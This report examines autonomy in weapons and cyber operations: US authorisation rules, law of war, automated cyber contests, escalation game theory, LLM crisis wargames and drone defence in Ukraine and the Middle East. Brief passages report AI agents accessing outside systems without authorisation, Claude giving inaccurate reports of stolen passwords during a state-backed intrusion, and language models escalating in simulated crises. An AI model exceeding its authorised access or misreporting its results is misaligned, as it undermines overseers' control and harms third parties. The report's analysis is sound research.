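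The memorandum also has a rule for cases where it is unclear who is behind an attack. Officials must assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly under its direction, unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. The rule prevents endless delay over groups with unclear ties to a government. But a state's hackers can pose as criminals, and the better their disguise, the more likely an American company is to attack a foreign government's operation by mistake. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reports warnings about misidentified attackers and escalation.

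| | PPD-20, 2012 to 2018 | Since 2018, as far as is public |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic on one's own network | The network's owner | No published change |
| Disrupting another's network | Authorised agencies; the President if significant consequences were likely | The Pentagon for military operations; two programme directors for company-run ones |
| Causing death | The President | Unknown for military operations; the programme directors may not approve it |

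Federal law requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of Congress in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation or the use of a cyber capability as a weapon. So although the annual reports on autonomous weapons don't cover cyber tools, the committees may learn of their use sooner than they would learn of the approval of a new drone.

### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

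The law of war still applies to cyber tools, but its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions protect civilians mainly against "attacks", and many cyber operations do not qualify as attacks. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* classifies cyber operations largely by their effects. Causing a meltdown at a nuclear plant, opening a dam above a populated area or crashing aircraft by disabling air traffic control could each be a use of force, just as if bombs had caused the damage. Defacing a government website or briefly interrupting internet service would generally not be an attack.

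Many operations fall between these cases. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international legal experts, defines a cyber attack as an operation that can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The experts disagreed about when a computer that no longer works counts as damaged. The ICRC defines attacks more broadly, to include disabling a computer or network during an armed conflict, even if the hardware survives. If a tool wipes the software from a thousand civilian computers, the attacker's duties may depend on which view its lawyers hold.

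The Pentagon's manual still sets some rules below the threshold. For example, forces should avoid causing civilians unnecessary inconvenience. Under the manual, not all cyber capabilities are weapons, but lawyers must review those that are. The military services decide which need review. Rules of engagement add limits for particular forces and missions, but the Pentagon keeps most of the details secret.

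### From automatic patching to AI-run intrusions

When the Pentagon issued the first directive, its research agency DARPA was already looking for ways to automate cyber operations. In a solicitation for a project called Plan X, quoted by Nextgov, DARPA sought a system in which planners could mark actions for execution "without operator monitoring". It also asked how a mission's program could keep operating by itself if communications failed. The directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on drones from choosing new targets in that situation. A cyber program that continued only against targets a person had chosen earlier would be consistent with that rule, but the directive excluded cyber tools and so did not require this limit.

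Snowden described a more ambitious project to James Bamford in Wired in August 2014. He said the NSA was developing a program called MonsterMind, which would recognise the start of a foreign cyberattack from patterns in internet traffic, block it and strike back without human involvement. He objected that attackers often route their traffic through other countries. Someone in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia, he said, and the United States might hit a Russian hospital in response. The claim that MonsterMind would retaliate automatically comes from his account, so it is weak evidence that the NSA had such a system.

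The evidence about automated defence is much better. In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of August 2016, seven computer systems competed on a closed network without human help. They had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, exploit the flaws in their rivals' copies and repair their own copies. A system could lose points if its repair slowed or broke a program. Mayhem won, earning its makers $2 million, but finished last when it then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference.

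DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used much larger programs of the kind that run real infrastructure. According to DARPA, the finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied repairs for 11. The average task cost about $152. This is good evidence for automating repairs to one's own software, but the contest did not test whether a computer can safely retaliate, because no contestant had to work out who owned a remote machine.

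Attackers have also automated their work. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to breaking into it. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The group kept something like a human in the loop for the most important steps, presumably because this helped it succeed and not because a policy required it.

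In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation of how far models can get in a cyberattack by themselves. It gave them a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could take over a well-defended one. But it makes a purely manual defence look less realistic, especially for organisations with few specialists.

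In 2026, AI developers also disclosed several cases in which their own agents had accessed outside systems without authorisation. Under the approval rules, a president or a programme director approves a particular operation against particular targets, and that approval does not cover anything the software does beyond them. The White House memorandum requires a company to stop and report when this happens, but the company can do that only after somebody notices.

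### A counter-strike on the wrong server

Suppose an attacker is deleting files on a Pentagon network through a server abroad. Defensive software blocks the server's address within a second, then breaks into the server and disables it.

The server belongs to a hospital in a country that has nothing to do with the dispute. The attacker took it over months ago, but the hospital kept using it to send laboratory results to the wards. Doctors now have to postpone operations, and a patient may die. The attacker switches to another hijacked machine and continues the attack.

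The software correctly identified where the traffic came from but wrongly classified that source as the enemy, much as Patriot's computer classified a British jet as a missile because it fitted the profile. Better tracing would not have helped. For example, if the software traced every attack perfectly and struck back at 200 servers a year, 90% of them hijacked, and one hijacked server in 100 did medical work, it would hit a medical server about twice a year (200 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 1.8).

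Under PPD-20, the block would have been network defence, which needed no special approval. The counter-strike would have been a defensive operation on another's network. Officials would have needed to make reasonable efforts to find out who owned the server, and to get the third country's consent unless an exception applied. If they had learned that a hospital owned it, the risk to life would probably have ruled out emergency action and sent the decision to the President. Without built-in checks on ownership, software that strikes within seconds leaves no time for these steps, so an official who approved it in advance would in effect be approving strikes on servers whose owners nobody had identified.

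The law supports the same conclusion. If this happened during an armed conflict and the counter-strike counted as an attack, whoever launched it would have to do everything feasible to verify the target. Hospitals can lose their special protection only if they are used for acts harmful to the enemy, and normally only after a warning has been ignored. Staff who don't know about the hijacking have had no chance to stop it. Outside an armed conflict, disabling the server could still violate the third country's sovereignty.

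Retaliating so fast also brought little benefit. A cyber defender can often block an attack at the edge of the network and then spend an hour deciding what to do, while a ship's crew facing a missile has no such time. Once the Pentagon had blocked the server, an officer could have looked up its owner and asked the hospital or its internet provider to disconnect it. Blocking at the receiving end doesn't help if an attacker floods the connection with enough traffic, and it may not be enough if the attacker is already spreading through many networks that the defender doesn't control. Even then, providers can often filter the traffic before it arrives, so the case for automatic retaliation is much weaker than the case for automatic missile defence.

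### Whether cyber tools need a directive of their own

In his CSIS commentary, Allen supports the Pentagon's general approach and counts cyber weapons among the types of autonomous weapon that dozens of militaries already use with broad acceptance, but he gives no examples of cyber weapons. Automatic blocking is common and uncontroversial, but that doesn't mean governments accept worms that choose their own targets or software that retaliates by itself.

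There is also a practical case for the exclusion. Antivirus software selects and destroys hostile programs without human approval, so a broad definition of an autonomous cyber weapon could cover every computer in the Pentagon. Engineers sometimes update defensive software several times a day. If they had to repeat realistic tests for each update, attackers would get in during the delay. That risk is probably growing now that AI does much of the attackers' work.

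These are good arguments for exempting the defence of one's own network, but much weaker ones for exempting tools that act on other people's networks. In *Responsible Cyber Offense*, a 2021 article on the site Lawfare, Perri Adams, Dave Aitel, George Perkovich and JD Work argued that states should test their offensive tools before using them and constrain automation, among other limits. They proposed standards for states in general rather than a new Pentagon directive, but those standards resemble the duties that the exclusion removes.

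The NotPetya worm shows what can happen without such limits. Russian military intelligence released it in June 2017 through a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread by itself far beyond Ukraine, disrupted hospitals and shipping, and caused about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. When the Pentagon issued its first directive, an Ars Technica article summarised by OODA Loop had raised the question of whether a person should control the spread of worms, and noted that the directive did not require it.

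Designers can build some limits into cyber tools. Stuxnet was programmed to stop spreading on a set date in June 2012, and each infected USB stick could pass it on only a few times. These limits are roughly equivalent to the ones on time and area that the Pentagon now requires for autonomous weapons. Stuxnet still reached about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran, but it did little harm to most of them because its destructive part was designed to act on such a specific target.

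Deleting the exclusion for cyber tools would change less than either side might expect, because many of them would still avoid senior review under the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. A tool meant to burst a dam would need review. Officials would have to decide whether disabling a hospital's server counts as non-lethal. The directive already leaves the same question open for jamming a crewed aircraft's navigation.

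The bigger change would be to require every cyber tool that counted as a weapon to meet the standard of human judgement and pass realistic tests. Cyber tools would be harder to test than missiles, which the Army can fire on a range. Nobody can safely release a worm on the internet to see where it goes, and a laboratory copy of a few networks may leave out a badly configured hospital that the worm could reach. A separate cyber directive could set lighter tests for tools that act on one named machine, and stricter ones for tools that spread or choose their own targets.

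## The argument that speed forces humans out, and the risk of accidental escalation, 2016 to 2026

In March 2016, Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave cyber and electronic warfare as examples of the few fields where the United States would delegate authority to machines, because both move faster than a person can react. He doubted that this restraint would last. He said the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, read his remarks as a sign that a race for speed would end with machines holding lethal authority.

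The argument is that an attacker whose weapons select targets and fire by themselves can act before a person on the other side has approved a reply, so the defender automates its reply too. Each country can foresee this, so each prepares to face autonomous weapons, even if it would rather nobody had them. Requiring human approval would then put either country at a disadvantage unless the other did the same. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outpaces human control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar".

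The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* makes the same case, but only for decisions where the difference in speed between attack and defence is becoming decisive. It would leave most other military decisions to people. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that people in very fast systems will approve decisions in bundles, defer too much to the AI or change settings without permission, which would leave only an illusion of control. This prediction is plausible given how Patriot crews behaved in 2003, but it could equally be a reason to build slower systems. James Johnson concludes in the journal Defence Studies that the spread of AI makes people more important throughout the chain of command, because machines can't reliably understand a strategic situation.

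### The race as a game

The assumptions are easier to see in a simple game where two rival countries each choose whether to keep human approval for every shot or to automate. If both keep it, each scores zero. Let *g* be what a country gains from being faster than its rival and *l* what it loses from being slower. The risk of accidental escalation lowers each country's expected score by *r*₁ if one of them automates and by *r*₂ if both do.

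A country that automates alone then scores *g* − *r*₁, and the other scores −*l* − *r*₁. If both automate, their speed advantages cancel out and each scores −*r*₂. With *g* = *l* = 4, *r*₁ = 1 and *r*₂ = 2, the payoffs are as follows, with country A's first.

| | B keeps approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| A automates | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

A does better by automating whatever B does, getting 3 instead of 0 if B does not automate and −2 instead of −5 if B does. B faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both automate and score −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither automated.

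The result holds only if the gain from being the only fast side exceeds the accident risk of automating alone (*g* > *r*₁), and the loss from being the only slow side exceeds the extra accident risk of automating as well (*l* > *r*₂ − *r*₁). Values that don't meet both conditions produce a different game.

| Assumption changed | Automating alone | Staying slow alone | Both automate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
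| None | 3 | −5 | −2 | Both automate |
| Accidents are much worse when both automate (*r*₂ = 8) | 3 | −5 | −8 | Each wants to automate only if the other does not |
| Being faster gains little (*g* = 0.5) | −0.5 | −5 | −2 | Both keep approval or both automate, depending on what they expect |
| Speed matters little either way (*g* = *l* = 0.5) | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | Both keep approval |

The third row probably fits two countries that don't want to attack but fear being attacked. Each would keep human approval if it trusted the other to do so. But with these numbers, a country does better to automate if it thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that its rival has. Neither can easily reassure the other because, as Altmann and Sauer point out, an autonomous weapon can look identical to a remotely controlled one, and its owner could change the software within minutes of an inspection.

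A government may also misjudge which game it is in. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people often overestimate how well new technologies work early on. A government that made this mistake would underestimate the risk of accidents and automate, even if the true costs were those in the second row.

The game also treats automation as a single choice, but a navy can automate the gun that shoots down incoming missiles and still require human approval to fire missiles back. The gun threatens only those attacking the ship, so it gives a rival little reason to automate its own attacks. This is a good argument for treating supervised defences more lightly than weapons that search for targets.

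### Escalation that nobody intended

The main objection to automating the use of force is that two automatic forces could start or widen a war before anyone decided to. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of drones close to each other during a political crisis. Each side's software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of attack, and the drones may be lost if it waits. One side's sensors mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, its drones fire, and the other side's drones respond to what is now a real attack. Neither side could have tested for this, because neither has the other's software.

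In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) asks how much damage a failing weapon can do before a person corrects it. A weapon that waits for approval before each shot gives its operator a chance to stop after the first mistake. A fully autonomous one might repeat the mistake until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same software might do the same. If 50 launchers each fired a missile every ten seconds and their commanders took a minute to notice and stop them, the launchers could fire 300 missiles at the wrong targets.

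Scharre credits people with keeping the Patriot accidents from turning into mass fratricide. The record only partly supports him, because the safeguard commanders added after the loss of the Tornado did not prevent the loss of the F/A-18.

Writers on accidental escalation usually compare it to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. According to the regulators' report, which Scharre summarises, a program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours, and high-frequency trading programs reacted to the sales and to one another. Other researchers dispute this account. In 2015, the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and an official at another agency called the alleged manipulation a significant cause of the imbalance behind the crash.

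Comparing a "flash war" to a flash crash exaggerates the danger in two respects. Trading programs interact millions of times a day, so rare combinations turn up quite often, whereas rival weapons seldom meet in peacetime. Trades also take a fraction of a second, while drones and missiles need time to reach their targets and forces need time to reload, so a flash war would probably unfold more slowly.

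In other respects, the comparison with the market crash understates the danger. Share prices recovered most of their losses the same day, and the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades, but nobody can cancel a missile strike. Markets also have regulators. During the crash, an automatic five-second pause on the Chicago futures exchange helped to stop the fall, and regulators later extended such circuit breakers to individual shares. Scharre points out that no outside authority can halt a war, so armed forces must build their own circuit breakers.

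An army could, for example, program its drones to return fire only against the drone that attacked them, and to stop after two minutes unless an officer renewed the order. This would limit how far a mistake could spread, even if the enemy set no such limits. The army would give up some speed, but much less than if an officer had to approve every shot.

### What the wargames found

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reports on a wargame in which players commanded both crewed forces and autonomous systems. The players changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, and the speed of the systems then led to unintended escalation. The report also concludes that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

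The most interesting result is the use of autonomy as a signal, because it gives countries a reason to automate that is unrelated to winning a fast battle. A leader who hands control to a machine shows that backing down will be difficult, even if the crisis began with a mistake. RAND calls the study exploratory. A single game can show that people might behave this way but not how often they would, and its designers had to decide how the machines would react.

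From 2024, researchers also ran crisis games in which language models, the technology behind chatbots, made the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues created eight fictional countries and had the same model play all of them for 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ran from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

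All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated in some way, and most did so even in games that started peacefully. Countries tended to build up their arms, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. But the models dated from 2023, and one lacked the usual training to make it less harmful. The researchers also warn that their instructions to the models probably affected the results. The games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have done better.

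*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts playing through a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

Payne's own study used the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced an intention that could differ from its action. Payne also added accidents, in which the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and only that model was told it was a mistake. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

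Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Against other models, Claude won all its games without a deadline and a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Payne reports that one model that seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. This fits the fear that time pressure makes leaders reckless, but each model played only 12 games against rivals, and the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. The deadlines also limited the number of turns, not the seconds a model had to think.

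*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a different result. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, let AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely. In a border dispute between two nuclear powers, the players found ways out of the conflict, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when one side was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson contrast this with Payne's games, 95% of which they say involved tactical nuclear use.

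League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives cause the escalation, while two other analysts, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, blame training texts full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and accept that they can't tell which explanation is right. Running one model a thousand times wouldn't show which is right either, because every run would share that model's biases. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the goals and the way players choose their moves.

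If they are right about objectives, the finding is only partly reassuring, because governments do give their forces objectives. But the models in these studies chose policies for whole countries, turn by turn, and none controlled a weapon that had seconds to fire. The studies are therefore evidence about AI as an adviser to leaders, and they provide very little evidence about whether two automatic defences would set each other off.

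### Defences that leave time to decide

A country that can survive a first strike doesn't have to respond within seconds. If an air force keeps 48 aircraft at four bases and a surprise attack destroys everything at those bases, it loses them all. If it spreads the aircraft evenly over 16 bases, the same attack leaves 36, and commanders have hours to decide what to do. Concrete shelters, decoys and spare runways have a similar effect. In the game above, such measures reduce both the attacker's gain from speed and the defender's loss from being slow, so they help both sides keep human approval.

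Automation can also give people more time. Horowitz points out that software that recognises a missile launch sooner would leave leaders longer to think about their response. He also notes, in NTI's *Risky Business*, that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose faster as well as win faster, which should make a careful government less eager for it.

Delegating authority in advance also saves time. A government can let a base commander fire on any aircraft that crosses a certain line and ignores a warning, without first calling the capital. A person on the spot still judges whether the aircraft is hostile, but that person may know little about the wider crisis. Horowitz counts delegation among the less stable arrangements for nuclear weapons.

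None of these methods helps a ship with ten seconds to stop a supersonic missile. They are also expensive, and an enemy may find and attack dispersed forces anyway. Recent wars provide better evidence than any game about how well defenders cope with mass attacks.

### Missiles in their first three minutes

Missile defence in the boost phase, while the rocket's engine is still burning, is a harder case. The flame is easy to see from space, and the missile has not yet released its warheads and decoys. But a solid-fuelled intercontinental missile burns for only about three minutes. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit to hit missiles during this phase.

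If a missile burns for 180 seconds and satellites need 45 seconds to detect it and work out its course, an interceptor that covers 4 km a second could reach the missile from up to 540 km away while it is still burning. If an officer took 30 seconds to approve the shot, that distance would fall to 420 km. The area that each interceptor can cover shrinks with the square of the distance, so the country would need about 65% more interceptors in orbit, since (540 ÷ 420)² is about 1.65. These are round figures, but they show that human approval here is partly a matter of money, because a government could make time for it by paying a very high price for the extra interceptors.

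Whether software should fire interceptors without human approval depends largely on how much harm a mistake could do. Countries and companies launch several hundred rockets into space every year, and armies test missiles. If the software mistook one launch in 10,000 for an attack, then at 300 launches a year it would fire at a harmless rocket about once every 33 years. The rocket might be carrying astronauts. If it belonged to Russia or China, the government there could take the interception for the start of a war.

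The Pentagon could require human approval in normal times and let the President switch to automatic fire in a crisis, much as a captain decides to put a ship's gun on automatic. But a rival is most likely to misread a mistaken interception during a crisis. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so later layers of defence can attack its warheads on the way, which reduces the need for such a switch. Decoys make these later interceptions more difficult.

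Under the Pentagon's directive, an orbital interceptor that fired automatically would probably need senior review even if an operator could stop it. The exemption for defending people covers "local defense", and hitting a missile over another continent would be difficult to describe as local.

A successful boost-phase defence could also encourage other countries to automate. Horowitz argues that the more confident a country is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. If Golden Dome made Russia or China doubt that their own missiles would get through, they might turn to faster launch procedures or uncrewed nuclear weapons. In 2018, President Putin announced one such weapon, an underwater drone now known as Poseidon, though Horowitz notes disagreement about how close it is to deployment.

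### Who may launch nuclear weapons

The United States applies a stricter rule to nuclear weapons than to other weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The directive on autonomous weapons has no such requirement. Also in 2022, Britain, France and the United States set out similar principles for nuclear powers in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

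The case for the stricter rule rests on the scale of the damage and also on people's need for time to check false alarms. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Altmann and Sauer note that both superpowers had several such false alarms, and that people had time to check them because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

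As with Patriot, the rarer real attacks are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If there were one false alarm every ten years and one real attack every 1,000 years, about 99% of alarms would be false. Horowitz points out that engineers would also have to train an AI warning system on simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones.

A country with a secure second strike also risks less by waiting. Its missile submarines at sea can retaliate hours or days after an attack, so it doesn't have to launch on a warning alone. Horowitz doubts that drones and AI will soon make these submarines easy to find. He adds that leaders usually want to keep control over escalation, which gives them a reason not to hand the decision to a machine. But he accepts that there is no good evidence yet on how AI will affect nuclear stability, and his argument is weakest for countries that fear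 losing their weapons in a first strike.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter because it feared that a nuclear attack could leave it unable to order retaliation. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and launch rockets that broadcast the order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Payne also cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

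In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement did not define human control or provide a way to check compliance. Biden left office two months later. In spring 2026, Horowitz still cited the statement as a sign that both countries want to avoid an accidental war. He listed China, France, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, as having said that they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions.

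The statement is narrower than the American policy of 2022, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information that decision is based on. A president could decide personally, as the statement requires, while relying on an AI system's warning that nobody had time to check. Horowitz suggests that governments could also agree on human involvement in early warning. For other weapons, he proposes an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement. Countries would share information about deployments so that an accident is less likely to be mistaken for an attack.

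## Mass drone and missile attacks in Ukraine and the Middle East, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, Russia has launched waves of Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukrainian cities, Iran has fired large salvos at Israel and at American bases, and the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, have attacked ships in the Red Sea. Armies in these wars have automated more of their weapons because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator, and because mass attacks contain more targets than a person can approve one at a time.

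### When jamming cuts the link

Most small attack drones at the front in Ukraine send live video to a pilot, who steers them into the target. A jammer near the target can overpower the pilot's signal over the last few hundred metres, and hills or buildings often block it as the drone descends. Engineers therefore added terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target on the screen, software follows that patch of the image, and the drone keeps steering towards it after the link fails.

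If the drone flies at 25 metres a second and the jammer has a range of 500 metres, the pilot has no control for the last 20 seconds. The Pentagon would still class the drone as semi-autonomous, like a homing missile, because a person selected the target. But the pilot can't call off the attack if soldiers surrender or an ambulance pulls up in that time. This matters much more when the target is a person than when it is a dug-in gun.

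Smoke or a passing vehicle can also make the software lose the target. Designers can program the drone to respond by diving at the last known position, crashing on empty ground, or searching for something similar. A drone that searches is an autonomous weapon, even if its maker sells it as an ordinary drone with protection against jamming.

To get around jamming, both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the video and the pilot's commands, and no jammer can affect it, so the pilot keeps control until impact. However, the fibre adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

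Drones now cause most of the deaths and destruction at the front, although the exact share is uncertain. In Censor.NET's *Former Defence Minister Fedorov announced launch of "Army of Robots"*, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, says drones account for more than 95% of strikes. According to 24ur's *Fedorov* (2026), the ministry said in June that drones took part in more than 90% of confirmed strikes. Neither figure measures how many of those drones finished the attack without a pilot controlling them.

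### Forty drones in two minutes

Suppose 40 drones arrive within 120 seconds and an operator needs 15 seconds to check and approve each shot. One operator can handle eight drones (120 ÷ 15), so the defence needs five operators.

Five operators are enough only if every shot hits and the work is spread evenly. If interceptors hit 70% of the time and each miss needs a fresh approval, the operators must approve about 57 shots (40 ÷ 0.7), which takes eight people. If each operator covers one sector and half the drones come through the same one, its operator has time to approve shots at only eight of those 20 drones, leaving 12 that nobody gets to.

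The defence could instead let an operator approve groups of drones, or let the weapons fire automatically within set limits.

| | What a person still judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Five operators, one approval per drone | Whether each object is a proper target | No time to spare for misses or an uneven attack |
| One operator, approval by group | Whether the group as a whole is hostile | A friendly aircraft among the drones gets the same approval |
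| Automatic fire within limits | Area, duration, target profile, when to start and stop | Nobody checks an object before the weapon fires at it |

One operator approving targets by group could spend 30 seconds on each of four groups of ten drones. That is enough time to judge a formation by its course and speed, but three seconds per drone is too short to examine each one. The operator must also know which objects are in the group, because no human has selected an eleventh object that the software adds after the approval.

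When guns fire automatically, people exercise judgement by setting the limits on that fire beforehand. According to Centrum.cz's *Raketa za 30 milionů je minulost* (2026), the original Shaheds flew at about 150 to 180 km/h, mostly 100 to 500 metres above the ground. A commander could let guns fire only at objects that match that profile, in one sector, for ten minutes. Some light aircraft also match it, so the safest limit is probably to keep all friendly and civilian aircraft out of the sector. A supervisor could still stop the guns, but with a new drone arriving every three seconds, they would have little chance to veto individual shots. In practice, they could only let the whole defence fire or switch it off.

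Detecting the drones earlier may be the best way to keep individual approval. One operator needs ten minutes for 40 approvals and must start eight minutes before the first drone arrives to finish in time. A drone flying at 180 km/h covers 24 km in those eight minutes, so a radar network that tracks and identifies the drones 24 km further out would reduce the number of operators needed by four. For drones flying at 400 km/h, the extra distance would be about 53 km.

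Russia's newer jet-powered drones fly at roughly that speed. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that they can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds. The higher speed alone would cut a minute to only about 27 seconds, so the crews must also be noticing the drones later. A plausible reason, given by Centrum.cz, is that the drones fly at 4,000 to 7,000 metres, where they are hard to see at night and their sound reaches the ground late and from a misleading direction. They are also out of the guns' range until they dive.

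### Ukraine's interceptor drones

An interceptor drone chases an attack drone and rams it or explodes beside it. If a pilot has to fly each interceptor by video and a chase takes three minutes, defending against 40 drones that arrive within two minutes requires 40 pilots. Automating the flight while leaving the choice of target to a person would reduce that to the five operators in the example above.

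Fedorov announced an interceptor of this kind in June 2026, while he was still minister. Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* quotes him as saying it automates 95% of the process, from launch to the destruction of the Shahed. An operator watches the targets in real time, selects one and gives the command to strike. The system then guides the interceptor to the target, recognises the Shahed and locks on to it.

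The 95% figure is a poor measure of human control, because the remaining 5% includes the choice of target. Despite the headline, the interceptor would be semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, provided it attacks the drone the operator selected. If it flies to the right area and then locks on to the nearest object shaped like a Shahed, the computer has in effect made the final selection. Hitting another Shahed would do no harm, but the object could be a friendly drone.

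Fedorov also said the interceptor had passed combat testing in the Kharkiv region, less than a year after the prototype. His ministry supported the project through Brave1, its programme for defence start-ups, so he had an interest in presenting it as a success. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine a déjà testé au combat ses premiers drones* notes that no independent technical evaluation of the interceptor is public and that outsiders know little about how often it succeeds. It also warns that jamming, decoys, civilian aircraft and friendly drones in the same airspace could make automatic interception harder.

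The evidence for interceptor drones in general is better. Gândul's *Ucraina pregătește introducerea dronelor interceptoare autonome împotriva Shahed-urilor rusești* cites a Reuters figure of about 1,500 Russian drones shot down by interceptors. It also says that Ukraine granted the first licence to produce one model, the Octopus, in January 2026, and that a production line in Britain could make several thousand a month. But these figures do not separate automated interceptors from those a pilot flew all the way to the target.

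Ukraine is also automating guns. The New Voice of Ukraine's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) describes more than a dozen turrets near Kyiv that use AI and computer vision to hit jet drones on their final approach. Its source is Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an air force reserve officer who works in the defence industry. "AI-guided" could mean that a turret aims automatically but a person pulls the trigger, or that it also fires without a human decision. A crew with six seconds to respond would have a strong incentive to let the turret fire by itself.

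### Iran's salvos, 2024 to 2026

On 13 April 2024, Iran launched more than 300 drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles at Israel. American forces shot down 70 of the drones and three ballistic missiles. American fighter crews told CNN that they had felt overwhelmed at times, according to Euronews' *طيارون أمريكيون شاركوا بصد الهجوم الإيراني على إسرائيل* (2024). One officer recalled that the jets ran out of missiles in perhaps 20 minutes. Iran's drones took hours to reach Israel, so the crews lacked missiles more than time to approve shots.

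Israel reduces its crews' workload by ignoring part of an attack. Iron Dome, its system against short-range rockets, calculates where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. If 24 of the 40 weapons in the earlier example were rockets heading for open ground, the defence would need two operators instead of five. Officers then exercise judgement by mapping the places worth defending, which they can do without time pressure. The method works because a rocket's path is predictable, whereas a drone heading for an empty field may still turn towards a town.

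Later attacks were much larger. During the 12-day war of June 2025, Iran launched about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel, according to the Israeli military. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, lasted until a partial ceasefire in April. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, told Congress that American and allied defences had intercepted more than 1,600 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles during the campaign, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Η μεγαλύτερη μάχη αεράμυνας στην ιστορία μας»*. These totals do not show how many of the interceptions a person approved individually.

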